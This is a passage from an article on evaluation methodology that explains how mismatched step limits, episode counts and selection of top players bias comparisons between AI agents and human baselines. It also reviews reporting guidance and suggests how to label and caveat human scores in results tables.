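|---|---|---|---|
| Never lower it | Coins found, achievements unlocked, goals reached | An agent's lead stands | A human lead stands |
| Never raise it | Share of episodes survived to the limit | A human lead stands | An agent's lead stands |
| Lower it by a known amount at most | Crafter return (0.9) | An agent's lead stands if it exceeds that amount | A human lead stands if it exceeds that amount |
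| Raise or lower it by any amount | Money held, latest submission, points per minute | Neither lead is safe | Neither lead is safe |

The table assumes that the announced limit does not affect play. This is often doubtful, because many agents are told their limits. The harness for the postdoc-level problems, for example, restates the time, token and message budgets in the agent's instructions.

If a score can't fall during an episode, we only need the weaker assumption that players who expect a longer episode don't finish with lower scores than those who expect a shorter one. That is usually reasonable, since a player with more time can still do everything that worked in the shorter episode. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did better on aircraft design when its stated limit was eight hours instead of four. An exception would be a player who spends the early part of a long game on preparations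 and dies before they raise the score.

### Different numbers of episodes

A mismatch in episode counts doesn't bias a comparison of averages toward either side, but it affects how large a lead must be to suggest a real difference. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 episodes and people succeed in 50 of 100. If the episodes are independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent would have needed a lead of roughly 30 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

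Other statistics do drift, and for them the same reasoning applies as for step limits.

| Statistic | Agent had fewer episodes | Agent had more episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Either lead stands if it exceeds the noise | Either lead stands if it exceeds the noise |
| Best-of-n, pass@k, Crafter score | An agent's lead stands | A human lead stands |
| Worst-of-n | A human lead stands | An agent's lead stands |

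These drifts are averages over many repetitions, so the leads in the last two rows also have to exceed the noise.

Selecting the best players has a similar effect to selecting the best episodes. In Learn2Play Bench, the best agent's peak score is 81.8, compared with 84.3 for the best person in each game and 79.1 for the best three, so whether people or the agent lead depends on how many top players Li and colleagues include. This selection favors people, so it could explain why the single best person beat the agent, but not why the agent beat the top three. The agent's ability to write programs might explain its lead over the top three.

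When a comparison has several mismatches, a conclusion is safe only if all of them favored the side that scored lower. *AppSci-Bench* leaves out the agent's failed attempts, which favors the agent. On three tasks the agent still scored no higher than either of the two people, and the missing failures can't explain that result.

On most tasks, however, the paper reports that the agent trailed the stronger of the two human attempts. The better of two attempts is typically about 0.56 standard deviations above the average, which favors the humans. The two mismatches therefore bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which matters more.

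### What reviewers and official guidance recommend

The information needed for this reasoning is often missing. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws recommendations for human baselines from research on measurement and AI evaluation, then turns them into a checklist and uses it to review 115 baselines. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. A summary of the paper for general readers mentions two common faults: too few human participants, and tasks that look the same but differ in practice. A comparison between a 150-step game and a 10,000-step game with the same name would have the second fault.

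In Kang and colleagues' review of one field, 28 of the 49 reports that included a human evaluation didn't state how many people took part. Readers of those reports can't calculate a standard error that allows for differences between people, or tell how much a best score depends on the number of players.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has several items that would expose a mismatch. Developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and the resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human statistic is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's, they should justify the choice. This last item would apply to a comparison between a person's best game and an agent's average.

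Government guidance is less specific about human baselines. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the work of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends statistically robust human baselines as a way to judge whether a score is strong or poor. It gives more detailed advice on episode counts, saying that evaluators should run several trials per item, document the number and how they combined the results, and report the uncertainty. It also warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k.

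The network's guidance excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results, although the network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Evaluators who want to compare an agent with people therefore need other guidance, such as a draft from the US standards institute NIST that the network refers them to. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, says that the draft covers agent systems and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

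Along with a list of the differences, readers need to know which side each one favored, because that determines whether the conclusion stands.

### Accounting for every episode

A results table may list a different number of episodes than the researchers started. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Mini-Psych-Agent* how to account for the difference. They tested three language models with five kinds of memory on 25 psychology tasks, using five random seeds for each combination.

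| Stage | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,875 |
| Stopped at a screening step in the mood task | 50 |
| Incomplete for other reasons | 13 |
| Completed | 1,812 |
| Completed in the 23 tasks with categorical choices | 1,718 |
| Kept for the main analysis of those tasks | 1,690 |

The 23 tasks account for 1,725 planned episodes, of which seven were incomplete. The researchers compared the five kinds of memory only on seeds where all five had finished, so each incomplete episode also removed the four completed episodes with the same task, model and seed. They therefore dropped 28 completed episodes in total.

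Overall, 97% of the episodes were completed, but the breakdown shows that 50 of the 75 episodes planned for the mood task stopped at its screening step. An agent's average mood score would therefore describe only the third that passed.

The reason an episode failed matters as much as the number of failures. In this study, an invalid or truncated action ended the episode, and Cao and colleagues recorded the failed runs separately. That is reasonable for comparing kinds of memory. In a comparison with people, however, an invalid action is usually the agent's mistake and should count against it, whereas a server crash is a good reason to rerun the episode. Seven failures in 1,725 episodes could change an overall success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, but one missing episode in a test of ten could change it by up to 10 percentage points.

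A rule such as "the average of three successful attempts" is informative only if the total number of attempts is also reported. If three of five attempts succeed and average 70 points, the average over all five is 42 when failures count as zero.

Human data need the same accounting. In the image-question study, Kang and colleagues rejected participants who didn't finish the calibration or the session in time. Researchers often do this to exclude inattentive participants. But an agent that runs out of time normally stays in the results as a failure, so humans and agents are held to different rules.

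In one side experiment, Li and colleagues had nine runs with an extended budget. They left these runs out of the main results but also reported the effect of including them. Claude Opus 5's average improvement per episode changed from 4.10 points to 4.07, and Qwen 3.8 Max's from 3.16 to 3.34, so readers can see that leaving the runs out made little difference.

### A model table and caveat

The Crafter results from Synth Laboratories, with ten games of about 150 steps, make a good test of how to present a mismatch. If a paper put the human experts beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its table could look like this:

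| Player | Crafter score | Episodes | Step limit | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 150 steps | 18.0% | 10 | About 150 | Interface for language models |
| Human experts, up to 10,000 steps | 50.5% ± 6.8 | 100, by 5 people | 10,000 | Screen images, several hours of practice |

The step limit appears in both the player's name and its own column, so that it stays with the score if somebody copies only the first two columns. The number of people appears beside the number of episodes because 100 games by five people are not 100 independent results. Hafner's published ± 6.8 is apparently the spread among five random groups of 20 games. Random groups mix the players, so the figure doesn't show how much individual experts differ.

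A two-sentence caveat could go directly below the table:

> The human score comes from an earlier study in which five practised experts played 100 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The agent played 10 episodes of about 150 steps. The shorter limit and fewer episodes both tend to lower the agent's score, so the gap does not show that the agent plays worse than people.

The first sentence gives the facts, and the second gives the direction of the mismatch and the conclusion it rules out. A phrase such as "the results are not directly comparable" leaves all of this out. It would also be too cautious if the agent had won, because the mismatch would then strengthen the result. The second sentence could then be: "Both differences tend to lower the agent's score, so they cannot explain its lead."

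If the paper has room, a column for the average share of achievements unlocked would be more useful than a longer caveat, because a small number of games doesn't bias that average.

### Whether to print the human score at all

One objection is that readers remember the number and forget the caveat, and the history of these scores supports it. Atari papers reprinted the same human figures for years after agents' episodes had become six times as long. Many news reports on GPT-6 Astra compared scores from two different harnesses.

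A qualification can disappear even within one abstract. Li and colleagues write that "top-performing human players" reach higher peak scores than the agents. Their next sentence describes how "humans" explore, although the exploration data come from the top three players in each game.

Putting the caveat in the label helps, because people who copy a number usually copy its label too. For tests that depend on fine detail, Kang and colleagues recommend labeling the human score "display-limited" if participants couldn't zoom in. Similarly, the label "Human experts, up to 10,000 steps" includes the step limit. The caveat is still lost when a journalist shortens the label to "humans", or when a chart shows a single dashed line marked "human level".

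The alternative is to leave the human row out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows this if developers explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. For the 150-step Crafter test, random play and older agents under the same limit would be good references. CogArena takes a middle course. It reports scores based on human data but makes no claim about whether the models did worse than people.

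If a table leaves out the human row, readers can still easily find the human score, and those who look it up will make the comparison without any caveat. They may also choose the wrong number, for example by dividing BALROG's share of achievements by the experts' Crafter score.

If the agent beat the human baseline despite a shorter step limit and fewer episodes, the human row belongs in the table because it supports a valid conclusion. If the agent lost under those conditions, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, readers may draw a conclusion from the row that the data can't support. The human score then fits better in the text, next to its caveat, and the table can compare the agent with players who had the same 150 steps.
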